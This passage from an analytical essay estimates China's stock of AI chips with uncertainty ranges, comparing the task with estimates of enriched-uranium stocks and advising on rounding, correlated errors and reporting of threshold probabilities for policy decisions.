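The middle row seems the most defensible. It allows for some overprecision and for structural errors, such as a much larger smuggling trade, without the huge corrections that laboratory results would imply. Its access range is almost the same as ChinaTalk's published range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, so ChinaTalk's range looks about wide enough, even though its width seems to come from assuming that all the errors move together.

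### What decades of study did for enriched uranium

Analysts have been estimating stocks of highly enriched uranium (HEU), one of the two main materials for nuclear weapons, for much longer than they have been estimating AI compute. Russia has never published how much HEU it has. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts, provides the standard estimates. *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, by Friess, Kütt and colleagues, gives the panel's figure for Russian HEU in or available for weapons at the start of 2024 as 672 tonnes, plus or minus 120.

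That margin hasn't shrunk in a decade. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Military Fissile Material Stockpile* (2013) put Russia's stock at 695 tonnes, also plus or minus 120. Estimates had improved somewhat before then, since *Consolidating fissile materials in Russia's nuclear complex* (2009) considered those for 2008 accurate to no better than 30%. But the remaining uncertainty is about what Soviet plants made before 1989, and further study adds little if the production records stay closed.

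The relative widths are surprisingly similar to those for chips:

| Quantity | Range | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's HEU | 552 to 792 tonnes | 1.4 |
| China's legal chip imports | 395,000 to 570,000 H100e | 1.4 |
| China's in-country total, correlation of 0.3 | 1.4 to 3.1 million H100e | 2.2 |
| Smuggled chips | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e | 5.5 |
| North Korea's HEU | 300 to 1,700 kg | 5.7 |

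The comparison is rough because IPFM's table attaches no probability to its margins, but it suggests that an estimate of a large, old programme can get to within about 18%, while one of a small, secret programme may be uncertain by a factor of five or six. Chips are easier to estimate than uranium in one respect, because the companies that sell most of them publish accounts. But the stock of chips changes a great deal every year, so analysts don't get three decades to study the same quantity. A published range of plus or minus 10% for all the compute in China would need a very good explanation.

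The uranium estimates also contain a structural disagreement. IPFM puts France's military HEU at 25 tonnes, plus or minus 6. A note to the same table mentions a 2014 analysis that supports 6 to 10 tonnes, each plus or minus 2, because the French enrichment plant may have run for less time and at a smaller capacity than analysts had assumed. The two ranges don't overlap, since the main one starts at 19 tonnes and the rival one ends at 12. If the assumed history of the plant was wrong, better data on the old model's inputs wouldn't have closed that gap. Friess and colleagues handled this well by printing the rival estimate with their own, but a reader who uses only the table's main figures will miss it.

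People also tend to drop the range when they reuse someone else's estimate. IPFM's *Countries* page gives 680 tonnes for Russia, including material not available for weapons, with no range. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) also gives no range for its world total of 1,240 tonnes. The tables in Friess and colleagues round such totals to the nearest 5 tonnes, although the uncertainty about Russia alone is 24 times as large. People are less likely to drop the range if it is in the same sentence as the median.

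### From 1,495,352 to "about 1.5 million"

ChinaTalk's figure for Chinese purchases of the H20 is 1,495,352 chips. Epoch AI values these chips at almost $18 billion, or about $12,000 each. At that price, changing the assumed average by one dollar changes the count by about 125 chips, so an exact count would require knowing the average price to within a cent. But You et al. use a range of $10,000 to $15,000 for 2024. Uncertainty about price alone gives a 90% interval of roughly 1.2 to 1.75 million chips. Rounding the figure to "about 1.5 million" therefore loses no useful information.

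The economist Charles Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for policy analysis that presents exact results when the exactness depends on assumptions with little support. He also argues that stronger assumptions give tighter but less credible conclusions. For the in-country total, the same data give an interval of 1.5 to 3.0 million H100e if an analyst assumes independent errors and accurate input ranges, and 1.3 to 3.5 million if the analyst assumes neither.

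Extra digits are fine in a data file because they keep rounding errors from building up when other people use the data. Epoch's database, for example, lists one batch of A100s as 147,645 chips, with a 90% interval of 113,423 to 191,482. In text, one or two significant figures are enough for totals like these. If the rounded components don't add up to the rounded total, the analyst should say so in a note rather than adjust a component to fix it.

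A published estimate should also give the in-country total and the access total separately, each with its date and unit. A reader who sees only "2.8 million" can't tell how much would remain available under a cloud ban. The estimate should state the assumed dependence between components and, where possible, also give the interval under independence. Otherwise, if two analysts with identical evidence publish different ranges because they assume different dependence, readers will think they disagree about chip counts.

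To compare two estimates, an analyst should simulate their ratio or difference directly. Epoch AI notes that two companies' intervals for Nvidia chips can overlap even when the company with the lower estimate couldn't plausibly have more chips, because both intervals include the same uncertainty about Nvidia's total sales. The same applies to China's share of world compute. If H20 prices were the only uncertainty, a lower price would raise the estimates of both China's stock and the world total, so dividing the top of one interval by the bottom of the other would combine two different prices.

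Finally, analysts should keep old versions of their estimates online, along with the intervals. If ChinaTalk and Epoch had done this for the revisions above, anyone could have checked whether the new values fell inside the old intervals.

### Are wide ranges useless to decision-makers?

An official can still use a range as wide as 1.3 to 3.5 million, because most decisions depend on whether the total is above some threshold. The chance that it is equals the share of simulation rounds in which the total exceeds that threshold.

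| In-country total above | Independent errors, ranges taken at face value | Correlation of 0.3, ranges widened |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million H100e | 95% | 86% |
| 2.5 million H100e | 16% | 26% |
| 3 million H100e | 5% | 11% |
| 4 million H100e | Less than 1% | 2% |

The choice of range hardly matters for a policy that makes sense if China has more than 1.5 million H100e, but it matters a lot for one that depends on 3 million. Suppose a measure costs $100 million and would save $1.2 billion if the total is above 3 million, and nothing otherwise (placeholder figures). Under the narrow range, the chance of a total that high is 5%, so the expected saving is $60 million and the measure isn't worth it. Under the wider range, the chance is 11%, so the expected saving is $132 million and the measure is worth it. If the wider range is closer to the truth, an official who relied on the narrow one would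 wrongly reject the measure.

The evidence doesn't yet settle whether more compute was smuggled into China than Chinese companies bought legally. The chance that it was is about 75% using Epoch's estimate of smuggling and about 50% using ChinaTalk's. Publishing a narrower range would only hide this uncertainty from an official who needs a firm answer. If a decision requires a single number, the median is the usual choice, but the mean is better when costs rise in proportion to the amount of compute. The mean for the in-country total is about 2.1 million.

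### A model statement

Using the widened ranges, an analyst could report the result like this:

At the end of 2025, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents of AI chips inside its borders (90% range: 1.3 to 3.5 million). Including chips abroad that Chinese organisations owned or rented, the total was about 3 million (2 to 5 million), after subtracting a small allowance for double counting. Most of the width of the first range comes from uncertainty about smuggling. Both ranges assume a correlation of 0.3 between the errors in the components, and both are about 30% wider on a log scale than the underlying estimates imply, because the ranges given for such estimates tend to be too narrow. If the errors were independent and the range were not widened, the first range would be 1.5 to 3.0 million. There is about a 10% chance that the chips inside China exceeded 3 million H100-equivalents, and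 about a 15% to 20% chance that the total including chips abroad exceeded 4 million. H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic performance, so they understate how useful some of these chips are for running models.
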